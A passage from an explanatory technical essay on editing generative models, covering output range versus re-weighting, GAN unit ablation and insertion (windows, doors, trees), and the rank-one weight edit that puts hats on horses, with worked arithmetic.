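# Model edits: adding new content or re-weighting what the model already generates

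## What it means for a generator to be able to produce something

A generative model is a neural network that produces images, text or sound resembling its training data. Its generator is a function that takes a random input, a prompt or both, and returns an output. The output depends on the generator's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. People can change a trained generator directly by altering a few weights or by forcing a few internal signals to chosen values. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed one layer of an image generator so that its horses wore hats, and argued that the edit did more than change how often the generator produced pictures it could already make. Whether they were right depends on what the generator could produce before the edit, so we need to define what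 "could produce" means.

A GAN (generative adversarial network) trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a second network that classifies images as real or generated. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and generates text by sampling one token at a time. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model, usually on a smaller, more specific dataset.

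GANs have the simplest structure. The random input is a latent code $z$, a vector of typically 512 numbers, and each code produces one image. The code passes through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on its input, using its own weights as constants, and outputs a feature map, which is a stack of grids with one number per location. Each grid is called a unit or channel. The StyleGAN v2 generators in the 2020 experiments have about 30 million weights in 14 convolutional layers (17 for the high-resolution face model).

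One can cut this series at any layer. In the notation of Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, the earlier layers $h$ turn the code into a feature map $r = h(z)$, the later layers $f$ turn that feature map into an image, and the whole generator is

$$G(z) = f(h(z)).$$

An edit can change which codes go into the generator, alter $r$ as it passes from $h$ to $f$, or change the weights inside $h$ or $f$. To compare these edits, we need the generator's range, which is the set of all outputs it can produce from its permitted inputs, however rarely. The range differs from the distribution, which also includes how often each output appears.

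### Re-weighting, and why zero stays zero

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces an output of kind $x$. (With images it has to be a kind, such as "a church with a fence in front", because any one exact grid of pixels has a probability of practically nothing.) Re-weighting multiplies each probability by some factor $w(x) \geq 0$ and then rescales so that the total is one again:

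$$p'(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y w(y)\,p(y).$$

If an output has probability 0.001 and we give it a weight of 100, leaving everything else at weight 1, then $Z = 0.1 + 0.999 = 1.099$, and the new probability is $0.1/1.099$, about 9.1%. A weight of 1,000 raises it to 50%, and 10,000 to 91%. But an output with probability 0 stays at 0 for every finite weight, because the numerator is always zero, so re-weighting can't add outputs to the range. It can remove an output by giving it a weight of zero.

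A model's output can be re-weighted without changing the network. Generating a thousand pictures and discarding the ones without a fence is a simple example. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (2019) describes a more careful method, which estimates how many times more likely each sample is under the true distribution than under the model's, and weights the sample by that ratio when computing averages.

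The same formula appears in the theory of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains language models by having a program check each answer and reward the correct ones. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) derive the ideal distribution when the reward is 1 or 0 and a penalty discourages drift from the original distribution $q$. That ideal is $q(y)e^{\beta R(y)}/Z$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. This re-weights $q$ with $w = e^{\beta}$ for correct answers and $w = 1$ for wrong ones. If 10% of answers were correct at the start and $e^{\beta} = 9$, half are correct afterwards, and the correct answers keep the same proportions relative to one another.

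Under the ideal formula, no correct answer can become rarer. But when Wu and colleagues compared a trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, with its base model at equal numbers of tries, the trained model solved 48 questions that the base model had missed and missed 175 that the base model had solved. Some of this difference is due to chance in sampling. Still, losses on this scale suggest that the training departed from the ideal formula, though re-weighting with different factors could also produce them.

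Changing the weights of the network is a different operation, because the range itself depends on them. A toy generator makes this plain. Let $z$ be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the output be the brightness of a single pixel,

$$G(z) = b\,z^{a},$$

with two weights $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 at first. Brightness then runs evenly from 0 to 1. Set $a = 2$ and it still runs from 0 to 1, but half the outputs now fall below 0.25 where a quarter did before. That edit altered a weight of the network and achieved only a re-weighting of its outputs. Set $b = 2$ instead and half the outputs land above 1, where the old probability was exactly zero. So the mere fact that somebody edited the weights settles nothing, and one has to compare the range before and after.

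### New combinations and new components

An output outside the model's old range can be new in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, it is a new combination of parts that the model could already produce separately. For example, in 2020 Bau and colleagues edited a church generator, which could already draw trees and towers, so that treetops grew out of the towers. In the stronger sense, the output contains a new component, which is a part, shape or style that the model could not produce in any setting before the edit. A giraffe would be a new component for the same church generator.

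The split between $f$ and $h$ explains why a generator can be unable to produce a new combination that its later layers could render. The later layers $f$ can take any feature map of the right size as input, but $h$ outputs only some of these maps. For example, $f$ might render some feature map as a tree on a tower, but if no latent code makes $h$ output that map, neither sampling nor re-weighting the samples will produce the image. Editing $h$ so that it outputs the missing map adds the image to the generator's range without changing $f$.

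The line between the two senses depends on how finely one divides an image into components. At the level of pixels there are no new components, because every image combines colours the model has used before, while at the level of whole images nearly everything is new. Objects, recognisable parts and styles are a sensible middle level, mostly because people and segmentation software (programs that label each pixel with the object it belongs to) can count them. A disputed case may well depend on whether one counts a hat as a single component or as a curved edge plus a dark patch.

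### Absent from the data, absent from the outputs

Saying that a model was never trained on something is different from saying that it never generates it, but people often confuse the two claims. On the project page for their 2020 work, Bau and colleagues say one aim is to let users make models "for which there is no existing data set", which concerns only the data. Each claim can be true or false, so there are four possible cases.

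| | The model generates it | The model does not generate it |
|---|---|---|
| **In the training data** | Beds and curtains in a bedroom GAN | Large human figures in a church GAN |
| **Not in the training data** | "Home" in a sentence where the training text only had "house" | Hats on horses before the edit, as Bau and colleagues report |

The "home" and "house" case is ordinary generalisation. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) uses it to illustrate how language models go beyond their training text. Because models generalise, the absence of something from the training data is weak evidence that they cannot produce it.

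The things that are in the data and never come out are stranger, and Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, went looking for them. They took 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones, ran a segmentation network over both sets to label every pixel with one of 336 object classes, and compared how much area each class covered. To summarise the gap they used a distance between the two sets of pixel counts,

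$$\mathrm{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ holds the average area per class, $\Sigma$ holds the covariances (how the areas vary together), and the subscripts stand for generated and training images. For bedrooms, an older GAN called WGAN-GP scored 428.4, Progressive GAN 85.2 and StyleGAN 22.6. Two random samples of real bedrooms scored 5.57 against each other, so even StyleGAN's gap was well above the noise. It matched the real pictures on beds, curtains and cushions and came up short on doors, wardrobes and people. In a Progressive GAN for churches the shortfall was in people, cars and fences. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, since people are more common than fountains in the church photographs and the generator neglected people all the same.

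These counts show that a class covers too few pixels, which is short of showing that it is missing. For the stronger claim Bau and colleagues turned to individual photographs. The direct test is latent projection, a search for the latent code whose output comes closest to a given photograph, with the weights fixed. On a 15-layer Progressive GAN this search failed even for images that the generator itself had made, so a poor match on a photograph proved nothing. They therefore solved an easier problem. Any image that $G$ can output, $f$ can output too, because $f$ could simply receive the feature map that $h$ would have given it. In symbols,

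$$\mathrm{range}(G) \subset \mathrm{range}(f),$$

and it follows that whatever $f$ cannot draw, $G$ cannot draw either. They trained a network to guess a latent code from an image, ran the guess through $h$ to get a starting feature map, and then nudged the signals in the early layers, with a penalty on large nudges, until the output of $f$ came as close to the target as it would go.

On generated images, this worked with over 99% accuracy. When reconstructing photographs of churches, the generator drew the scene without large human figures or the parallel lines of a fence, rather than smearing or distorting them.

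A failed reconstruction is evidence that $G$ cannot produce something, but a good one would show only that $f$ can draw it, and $G$ might still be unable to. The negative result is fairly strong for typical images, since the search reliably found what it should have in a sample of 100 generated images. It is weaker for outputs that $G$ produces once in a million codes, because the sample probably contained none of them and the search may do worse on them. The penalty on large nudges also kept the search near feature maps that $h$ would plausibly supply, so it did not cover everything $f$ can draw. Finally, each reconstruction concerns one photograph, while the claim of interest concerns a whole class of objects.

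### Testing for absence

The ordinary way to look for an output is to generate many samples and count. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving gives the largest rate that a count of zero leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand clean samples put the rate below 0.3%, and ten thousand put it below 0.03%, but no number of samples puts it at zero. Re-weighting can make even a very rare output common. An output at 0.03% rises to 75% when given a weight of 10,000. So even if ten thousand samples from before the edit are clean, an edit that puts some object into three quarters of all images could have amplified something the model already generated. The bound also assumes that the person or detector inspecting the samples recognises every hit. If a detector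 catches only half of them, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

The same arithmetic applies when people inspect a sample of the training data. The public LSUN collection has 126,000 church photographs. Someone who looks at a thousand of them at random and finds no giraffe still cannot rule out that the collection has nearly 380 photographs with giraffes. But a data set is finite, so someone with enough patience or a good enough detector can search all of it.

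Wu and colleagues report a case in which a small sample is misleading. On a set of dice puzzles, the base language model solved none in four tries per puzzle, 2% in eight, 54% in 2,048, and all of them in 8,192. The trained model solved 82% within four tries, so anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that training had added a new ability. However, some of the base model's successes at thousands of tries may be lucky guesses, since a checker may look only at the final answer and not at the reasoning.

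Counting free samples also misses solutions that a model rarely starts but can still complete. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) follows the families of solution that a language model uses for arithmetic problems during reward-based training. Some families seen early on were missing from 320 free samples later, which by the $3/n$ rule only puts their rate below about 1%. The model could complete such solutions again when given their opening step. At one late stage of training, supplying that step raised the completion rate for a chosen family from 1.8% to 21.2%.

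The way people usually sample from GANs makes all this worse. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* introduced what *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) calls the truncation trick:

 it redraws any number in the latent code whose size exceeds a threshold, which improves individual images and reduces their variety. In the terms above, every code beyond the threshold gets a weight of zero. StyleGAN has a gentler version, which *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes. StyleGAN first converts $z$ into a second code $\mathbf{w}$ (the letter is traditional and has nothing to do with the weight $w(x)$), and truncation pulls that code toward the average code $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$:

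$$\mathbf{w}' = \bar{\mathbf{w}} + \psi(\mathbf{w} - \bar{\mathbf{w}}).$$

At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\psi = 0$ a face generator returns a sort of average face every time. In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran their StyleGAN v2 models at $\psi = 0.5$, which halves every code's distance from the average.

Halving the distance of codes from the average makes rare outputs much rarer. Suppose that codes follow a bell curve along some direction, and that an unusual object appears only when the code lies more than three standard deviations from the average. Without truncation, about one sample in 370 qualifies. At $\psi = 0.5$, the original code has to lie more than six standard deviations out, and about one in 500 million does. (Real codes in StyleGAN need not follow a bell curve, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.) Finding no such objects in truncated samples therefore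 bounds their rate for the truncated generator but gives very little information about the full one. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023), a study of how varied GAN outputs are, left truncation off for this reason. Diffusion models have a similar setting called guidance, which makes images follow the prompt more closely, and *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) reports that truncation has a similar measured effect.

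### When every output is possible

The idea of a range hardly applies to language models. The last step of the network, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities and gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite string that the generation rules permit also has a probability above zero. As Hewitt and colleagues explain, training favors keeping a little probability on everything, because the loss on a word that occurs in the text is $-\log P$, which grows without limit as the model's probability for that word approaches zero.

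Taken literally, this means that no edit to a language model can ever add an output, and every edit is a re-weighting. But a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a probability of about $10^{-94}$ if all tokens are equally likely. Nobody will ever see that string, and raising its probability to even 1% would take a weight with more than 90 digits. Wu and colleagues therefore set a threshold $\epsilon$ and count a question as accessible only if the model's chance of answering it correctly exceeds $\epsilon$. Whether an output is absent then becomes a matter of degree, so a claim that an edit added something to a language model needs a threshold, or at least the probabilities before and after the edit.

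Common sampling methods reintroduce exact zeros. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those of the kept tokens. After the words "My name", the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ removes every alternative, including "was", which would also fit. Turning off this truncation makes "was" possible again without editing the model.

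## Removing windows and inserting doors

*GAN Dissection* (Bau et al., 2018) investigated whether a GAN that generates churches has internal signals for doors and trees, or whether those objects exist only in the finished pixels. The notation $G(z) = f(h(z))$ comes from this study, and the later work on editing generators grew out of it. The study used Progressive GANs, an early design for generating large images that starts training on tiny pictures and adds layers as the pictures grow. Each GAN was trained on LSUN photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms.

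The feature map $r$ must contain the information that a tree will appear, because $f$ makes the whole image from $r$. That information could be spread thinly over all 512 units of a layer, but Bau and colleagues looked for a small set of units on which the trees mostly depend.

### Matching units to objects

A unit in the fourth layer is an 8 × 8 grid of numbers, and the finished image has 256 × 256 pixels. The first step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the image and mark every pixel where its value exceeds a threshold. A segmentation network marks the pixels that show a given class of object, say trees. The score is the overlap of the two marked areas divided by their combined area, with both averaged over many images:

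$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u(z) \cap S_c(z)|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|M_u(z) \cup S_c(z)|}.$$

Here $M_u$ is the area where unit $u$ is above its threshold, $S_c$ is the area of class $c$, and IoU stands for "intersection over union". If each area has 100 pixels and they share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or about 0.33. The threshold is the value that makes $M_u$ most informative about $S_c$ on a separate set of images.

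One unit in a dining room generator scored 0.34 for tables, across tables of different colours and materials, seen from different viewpoints. The score is limited because the grid is too coarse to follow a table's outline closely. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a living room generator 65 of 512 matched sofas. Most of the object units were in layers 4 to 7. The first layer had almost none, and from layer 10 onward the units matched materials, edges and colours.

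Bau and colleagues also had people label all 512 units in one layer of the living room generator, based on the image patches that activated each unit most. For 201 units, at least half the labels were the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these, and raters accepted 149 of the 154. So the confident automatic labels are reliable, but people did not agree on a meaning for well over half the units.

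### Forcing units off and on

A unit that overlaps with trees may still have nothing to do with drawing them. To find out, one has to change the unit and look at the image. Let $r_U$ be the values of the chosen units and $r_{\bar U}$ the values of all the others. Ablation gives the image $x_a = f(0, r_{\bar U})$, and insertion gives $x_i = f(k, r_{\bar U})$, where $k$ holds the average value of each unit at places where the object appears. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the object the segmentation network finds:

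$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)].$$

Bau and colleagues divide this difference by the object's usual coverage, so that scores for rare and common objects are comparable. If trees normally cover 20% of the tested area, 50% after insertion and 5% after ablation, the effect is 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. Because the score combines insertion and ablation, a set of units can score well by being effective at only one.

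Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to force it. They initialized the coefficients from the overlap scores, adjusted them by gradient steps to increase the causal effect while penalizing large values, and kept the 20 units with the highest coefficients.

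In the conference room generator, ablating 20 units per object class removed most of the people, curtains and windows, measured by the share of each object's pixels that disappeared over 1,000 random images. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Each class's units were the same for every image, so nobody had to mark where a window was.

The choice of units matters. In another test, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units that were active in visibly garbled patches and measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The FID has the same form as the FSD but uses features from an image classifier instead of pixel counts, and a lower value means the images are closer to real photographs. Ablating these units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short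 version of the study, gives 52.87 and 32.11 for the same comparison, so the absolute values are not very stable, but the drop is nearly 40% in both.

### Why bedroom windows resist

Bau and colleagues repeated the window removal in generators for five kinds of scene. Windows were easiest to remove from conference rooms. Removing them from bedrooms was about as hard as removing tables and chairs from conference rooms. Where removal failed, windows shrank or became fewer, or the generator replaced them with something similar, such as a painting.

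Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how optional the generator has learned an object to be. Conference rooms have chairs by definition, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so on this view the generator never learned to leave them out. They did not test this hypothesis separately. The building-code argument is also a bit imprecise, because a code applies to a whole room and a photograph shows only part of one. A bedroom photographed towards an inner wall gives the generator an example without a window.

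A simpler explanation is that the bedroom generator may have more than 20 units that can draw windows. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found some evidence of this kind in a kitchen generator, which they report in a longer follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. One window unit predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the image will have a large window, but the generator also draws large windows when that unit is inactive. They take this as a sign that other units can draw windows too.

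Ablating more units would help distinguish the two explanations. If spare units are the reason, ablating 40 or 60 units should remove bedroom windows that remain after ablating 20. If the generator draws a window by default, without any unit having to signal it, ablating more window units won't remove many more windows. Both explanations could be partly right, since when an object is nearly always present, training does little to keep its signal in one place.

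In church images, ablating the 20 units that best matched trees removed only 53.3% of tree pixels over 10,000 images and left the buildings as they were. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the new image showed walls and windows behind it. Bau and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the generator computes parts of the building that the tree then hides. That may be so, but the ten or so layers after the ablated one could instead be filling the gap from the visible wall on either side. Distinguishing between these explanations would require looking for the hidden window in $r$ before removing the tree.

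### Doors on buildings and doors in the sky

To insert a door, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the fourth layer to their average value for doors at a single location of the 8 × 8 grid, which corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the image. On a building, a door usually appeared, and its size, angle, material and style fitted the wall. If the building already had a door there, that door got larger.

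The follow-up tested door insertion at every location in 10,000 generated churches, for a total of 640,000 insertions. Doors appeared easily on buildings, most easily on top of an existing window, but were nearly impossible to produce in trees or in the sky.

The forced values were identical everywhere, so the difference has to arise in the later layers. Bau and colleagues traced it by measuring how much each later layer changed, relative to the usual size of its signals. The small change at layer 4 grew until it peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the effect was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. So the later layers amplify a door signal much less where a door doesn't belong. The reason was still unknown in 2018. One possibility, which Bau and colleagues did not test, is that the later units that draw door panels need both a wall signal and a door signal to reach their working level.

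The experiment forced only 20 units, in one layer, to one set of values, so it doesn't show that $f$ cannot draw a door in the sky. Other work suggests that this intervention may be too weak. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) swapped groups of units between two images, and in their larger generators they had to change two successive layers to get a noticeable effect. In the talk slides *Rewriting Generative Networks*, Bau lists the door in the sky as "a difficult case" for weight editing, where the goal is to put a door in a patch of sky over a rooftop.

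### Removing things by changing weights

Ablation overwrites the outputs of some units each time the generator runs, leaving the stored weights unchanged. In a plain convolutional layer, the same result can be made permanent by setting the next layer's weights for those units to zero. Doing this for 30 units stops the next layer from responding to 30 separate input directions, so it is a rank-30 change. In their 2020 work on rewriting generators, Bau and colleagues instead used a rank-one edit, which changes the response to a single direction. That direction can be a mixture of many units.

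They compared the two methods on watermarks. Their StyleGAN v2 church generator sometimes drew text across the middle or bottom of an image, much like the stock-photo watermarks in its training data. They marked the text in ten generated images, found the 60 units most correlated with it, and zeroed either the top 30 or all 60. For the rank-one edit, they used the same ten images to find the direction. The target was one image from which zeroing the top 30 units had removed a watermark. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

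| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units zeroed | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units zeroed | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 30 more units made almost no difference to the bottom text (the drop from six to four could easily be chance), and it began to alter the church itself. The rank-one edit removed all the text and changed little else, although its only example of success came from the 30-unit ablation. If the edit had left text as often as the 60-unit ablation did, the chance of finding no text in a thousand images would have been only about 2%. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and all of these results are for truncated codes.

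The watermark result is evidence against removing bedroom windows by ablating more and more window units. If 60 units are too many to ablate for a bit of text, because they also help draw the church, then this approach may damage the bedroom before it removes the last window. A rank-one edit might work better.

Bau and colleagues did remove windows with such an edit, but from churches. After a rank-one change, the generator replaced a church's large central window with blank wall or, in some cases, a wall with other details. A rank-ten change removed trees in front of churches, but the generator could still draw trees beside the building. Ablating tree units, by contrast, reduces trees everywhere. Bau and colleagues show only pictures of these edits and give no counts. The pictures are the twelve images, out of 1,000 random ones, that responded most strongly to the direction of the edit,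 so they probably show it at its best.

### How much of this holds for newer generators

The watermark experiment was a partial re-test of *GAN Dissection* on a newer generator, by some of the same people, and the result was mixed. Ablation removed the text in the middle of the image but left some of the text at the bottom. Besserve and colleagues did another partial re-test on BigGAN, which generates images in the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Without using any labels for the units, they found groups of units that could be used to transfer an object or its background from one image to another.

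There is also indirect evidence that later GANs represent objects. The 2023 study *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* searched for changes to the latent code that make StyleGAN output a map of one kind of object instead of a photograph. The window maps were 98.6% accurate, against 99.0% for a large network used as a baseline. But a generator can represent where a window is without having a few units that would remove it if turned off. The 2025 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* describes the dissection method much as the original did and does not re-run it there. None of these works repeats the comparison of windows across five kinds of scene, so the evidence for the finding about bedrooms still comes from Progressive GANs from 2018.

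### Is removal only re-weighting?

Even an edit that removes something might add to a generator's range. If $h$ never outputs the ablated feature map $(0, r_{\bar U})$, the resulting image could be new, like the tree on the tower.

Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if the altered network, run on any latent code, always produces an image that the original network could also have made. A faithful intervention can therefore only re-weight what the model already generates, while an unfaithful one takes the generator outside its original range. They also show that an intervention is guaranteed to be faithful if the forced units only take values they would normally take together, and if those units depend on different parts of the latent code from the other units. In a Progressive GAN, all the units depend on the whole code, so this guarantee does not apply and one has to inspect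 the outputs.

Removing watermarks adds no new kind of image. At most 90 of the 1,000 unedited images had visible text, so at least 910 were already clean. Throwing away the marked images would have produced the same kind of picture and made clean ones about 1.1 times as common as before. The edit avoids discarding images, because it keeps the church and removes the text.

The other successful removals probably belong in the same group. Churches without trees are common. Bau and colleagues do not report how many unedited conference rooms lacked a window or how many churches lacked a central window, but neither seems rare. The 2020 follow-up gives a partial count for kitchens, since it used 800 generated images in which no window covered more than 5% of the picture.

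A windowless bedroom might be something the unedited model never generates. To find out, one could generate, say, 10,000 bedrooms with that model and look for any without a window. The segmentation network could do the first pass, but a person would have to check the images it flagged, because if it missed the windows in just 1% of the images, it would wrongly flag 100. I expect some would really have no window, since many bedroom photographs must face an inner wall. In that case, even removing windows would be re-weighting what the model already generates.

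The insertions show the same pattern. The model already routinely generated churches with doors, so adding doors to buildings only made them more common. Inserting a door in the sky, which would have been a new combination, failed. In the Progressive GAN experiments, forcing units worked well when the model could probably already generate the result, and badly when it might not have been able to.

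Removing content can also accidentally produce images outside the model's original range. When Bau and colleagues used a rank-three edit to stop a face generator from producing glasses, some faces kept the side arms of the frames, and some kept the distortion from the lenses. It seems unlikely that the generator produced faces with lens distortion but no lenses before the edit, though nobody searched for one.

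The best evidence that deliberate removal can produce something new comes from *BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022), a generator with a different design. One network lays out each bedroom as ten soft-edged ellipses, or blobs, each with a position, size and appearance. A second network, similar to StyleGAN v2, turns the blobs into an image. During training, the blobs came to represent particular objects without any labels. Setting a blob's size to a large negative number turns it off and removes its object from the image. This method can remove windows, lamps, paintings and even the bed, although bedrooms without a bed are extremely rare in the training data.

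This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the "choice" hypothesis. A bed is at least as fixed a part of a bedroom photograph as a window is, yet here it came out cleanly. The design of the generator seems to matter at least as much as how often the object appears. Another experiment supports this. When Epstein and colleagues deleted random blobs during training, the network spread each object over several blobs, and the objects became harder to control. That looks a lot like the spare window units in the kitchen generator.

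It is less certain whether the bedless bedroom was new to the model, because the layout network can shrink a blob to nothing by itself, and Epstein and colleagues do not report how often it does so to the bed. Turning off all the furniture gives a stronger case, because it produces an empty room, and Epstein and colleagues say the training data has none. The unedited model could draw one only if the layout network turned off every piece of furniture at once. If it never does, the empty room is a new combination of walls, floor and light that the model could already draw.

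## Putting hats on horses

To put hats on horses, Bau and colleagues changed the weights of a single layer in a StyleGAN v2 generator trained on two million LSUN photographs of horses. The change applied to every image the generator made afterwards. They used this method instead of forcing units on, which could not put a door in the sky.

### Copy, paste and context

The tool's user works only with generated pictures. In the copy step, the user browses them and brushes over an object, in this case a helmet on a rider's head. In the paste step, the user places that helmet on the head of one horse in another generated picture. In the context step, the user marks the heads of a few more horses (four in this example) to show where else the change should apply. One edit takes about eight seconds on a single graphics card.

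To make the generator reproduce the altered picture, Bau and colleagues change the weights in only one layer, and they allow very few kinds of change within it. They argue that fine-tuning all 30 million weights doesn't give a general rule, because so many free weights can fit a handful of examples without changing other horses in the same way. The mathematics below determines which kinds of change they allow.

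### A layer as a table of keys and values

Take a layer that receives 512 channels and returns 256, where each input location affects a 3 × 3 patch of the output. The input at one location is a vector $k$ of 512 numbers. The layer multiplies it by its weights and gets 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 numbers, which describe the patch. (Neighbouring patches overlap, and the layer adds them together.) So we can write the layer's 1.18 million weights as a matrix $W$ with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and its work at each location as

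$$v = Wk.$$

Bau and colleagues call $k$ the key and $v$ the value. The key describes what is at a location, such as the top of a tower, and the value describes what to draw there, such as a pointed roof. They found that one key matches the same sort of place in many church images. They also rendered single values with all surrounding features set to zero, and each still produced a recognizable bit of shape.

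In the 1970s, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson independently described how a matrix can store pairs like these. If the keys all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$ returns every value exactly, because each key cancels all the terms except its own. A matrix with 512 columns can hold 512 such pairs. An image generator presumably has to distinguish many more than 512 kinds of location, so their keys overlap and the matrix can't return every value exactly. Kohonen chose the matrix with the smallest total squared error. Bau and colleagues hypothesize that training makes each layer of a generator roughly such a matrix.

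### Changing one entry

Suppose the user wants the key $k_*$ (a horse's head) to return the value $v_*$ (a helmet). Many matrices would do this, and most of them would ruin the rest of the picture. The best choice is the one that does what the user asked and otherwise keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the old keys and the columns of $V$ are the old values, the problem is

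$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W_1 k_* = v_*.$$

This is a constrained least-squares problem, and we can solve it in three steps. First, the original weights $W_0$ minimize the same error without the constraint, so they satisfy $W_0KK^T = VK^T$. Second, adding the constraint adds one term to that equation, with an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

$$W_1KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

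Third, we subtract the first equation from the second, and $V$ drops out. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, which is what makes this a rank-one edit. The row vector comes from $d = C^{-1}k_*$, which depends on the key being changed and on $C$, a summary of how often the layer receives each kind of key. It doesn't depend on what the user wants to draw. A hat, a bow and a pair of antlers on the same horse's head would all use the same $d$ and differ only in $\Lambda$. The constraint then gives

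$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{d^Tk_*},$$

which is the requested change in the value, suitably scaled.

The formula holds even if training did not turn the layer into an optimal memory. We can define the old values as whatever the layer returns now, $V = W_0K$, which makes the first equation true automatically. The formula then gives the edit that meets the request while changing the layer's present responses as little as possible, on average. So a successful edit is only weak evidence that training produces an optimal memory, because the method would be sensible either way.

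### A worked example with two heads

A toy layer with two numbers in and two numbers out shows what $C^{-1}$ does. Let the first number of a key mean "this is a head" and the second "this belongs to a person". A horse's head then has the key $(1,0)$, and a rider's head has $(1,1)$. Let the value $(1,0)$ mean "helmet" and $(0,1)$ mean "bare". Suppose that the layer has received the rider's key 99 times and the horse's key once. (Real horse photographs would have it the other way round.) The weights that return the right value for both keys are

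$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

since $W_0(1,0)^T = (0,1)^T$ and $W_0(1,1)^T = (1,0)^T$. To compute $C$, we add up $kk^T$ over all 100 keys:

$$C = 1\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 99\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 99 \\ 99 & 99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

We want the horse's key $k_* = (1,0)$ to return "helmet". The direction is $d = C^{-1}k_* = (1,-1)$, which amounts to "a head that does not belong to a person". The requested change is $(1,0) - (0,1) = (1,-1)$, and $d^Tk_* = 1$, so $\Lambda = (1,-1)$. The edited weights are

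$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both keys now return $(1,0)$, so the horse gets a helmet. The rider's value is unchanged because $d$ is perpendicular to the rider's key.

A more obvious edit would use $k_*$ itself as the direction. The horse would still get its helmet, but the rider's key overlaps with the horse's, so the rider's value would move by the same amount, from $(1,0)$ to $(2,-1)$, or roughly two helmets and minus one bare head. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ removes the part of the direction that the two keys share.

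With two keys, the counts don't affect the result, because some direction always leaves the rider unchanged. They start to matter when there are more keys than dimensions. For example, a third key, $(0,1)$, could represent a rider's shoulder, which belongs to a person but isn't a head. If the layer has received it once, the direction (scaled so that the horse gets the full change) becomes $(1,-0.99)$. The rider's head then moves by 1% of the requested change and the shoulder by 99% of it, in the opposite direction. If the layer has received the shoulder 99 times too, the direction is $(1,-0.5)$ and each moves by half of the requested change.

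So the damage from an edit falls mostly on rare things. In their code's example, Bau and colleagues estimate the key statistics from 1,000 images generated with truncation on. An object that never appears in those images has no weight of its own in $C$, and the edit could distort it badly without anyone noticing. In principle, this is a second way for an edit to produce images that the generator never made before, though unintentionally.

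### From the formula to a working edit

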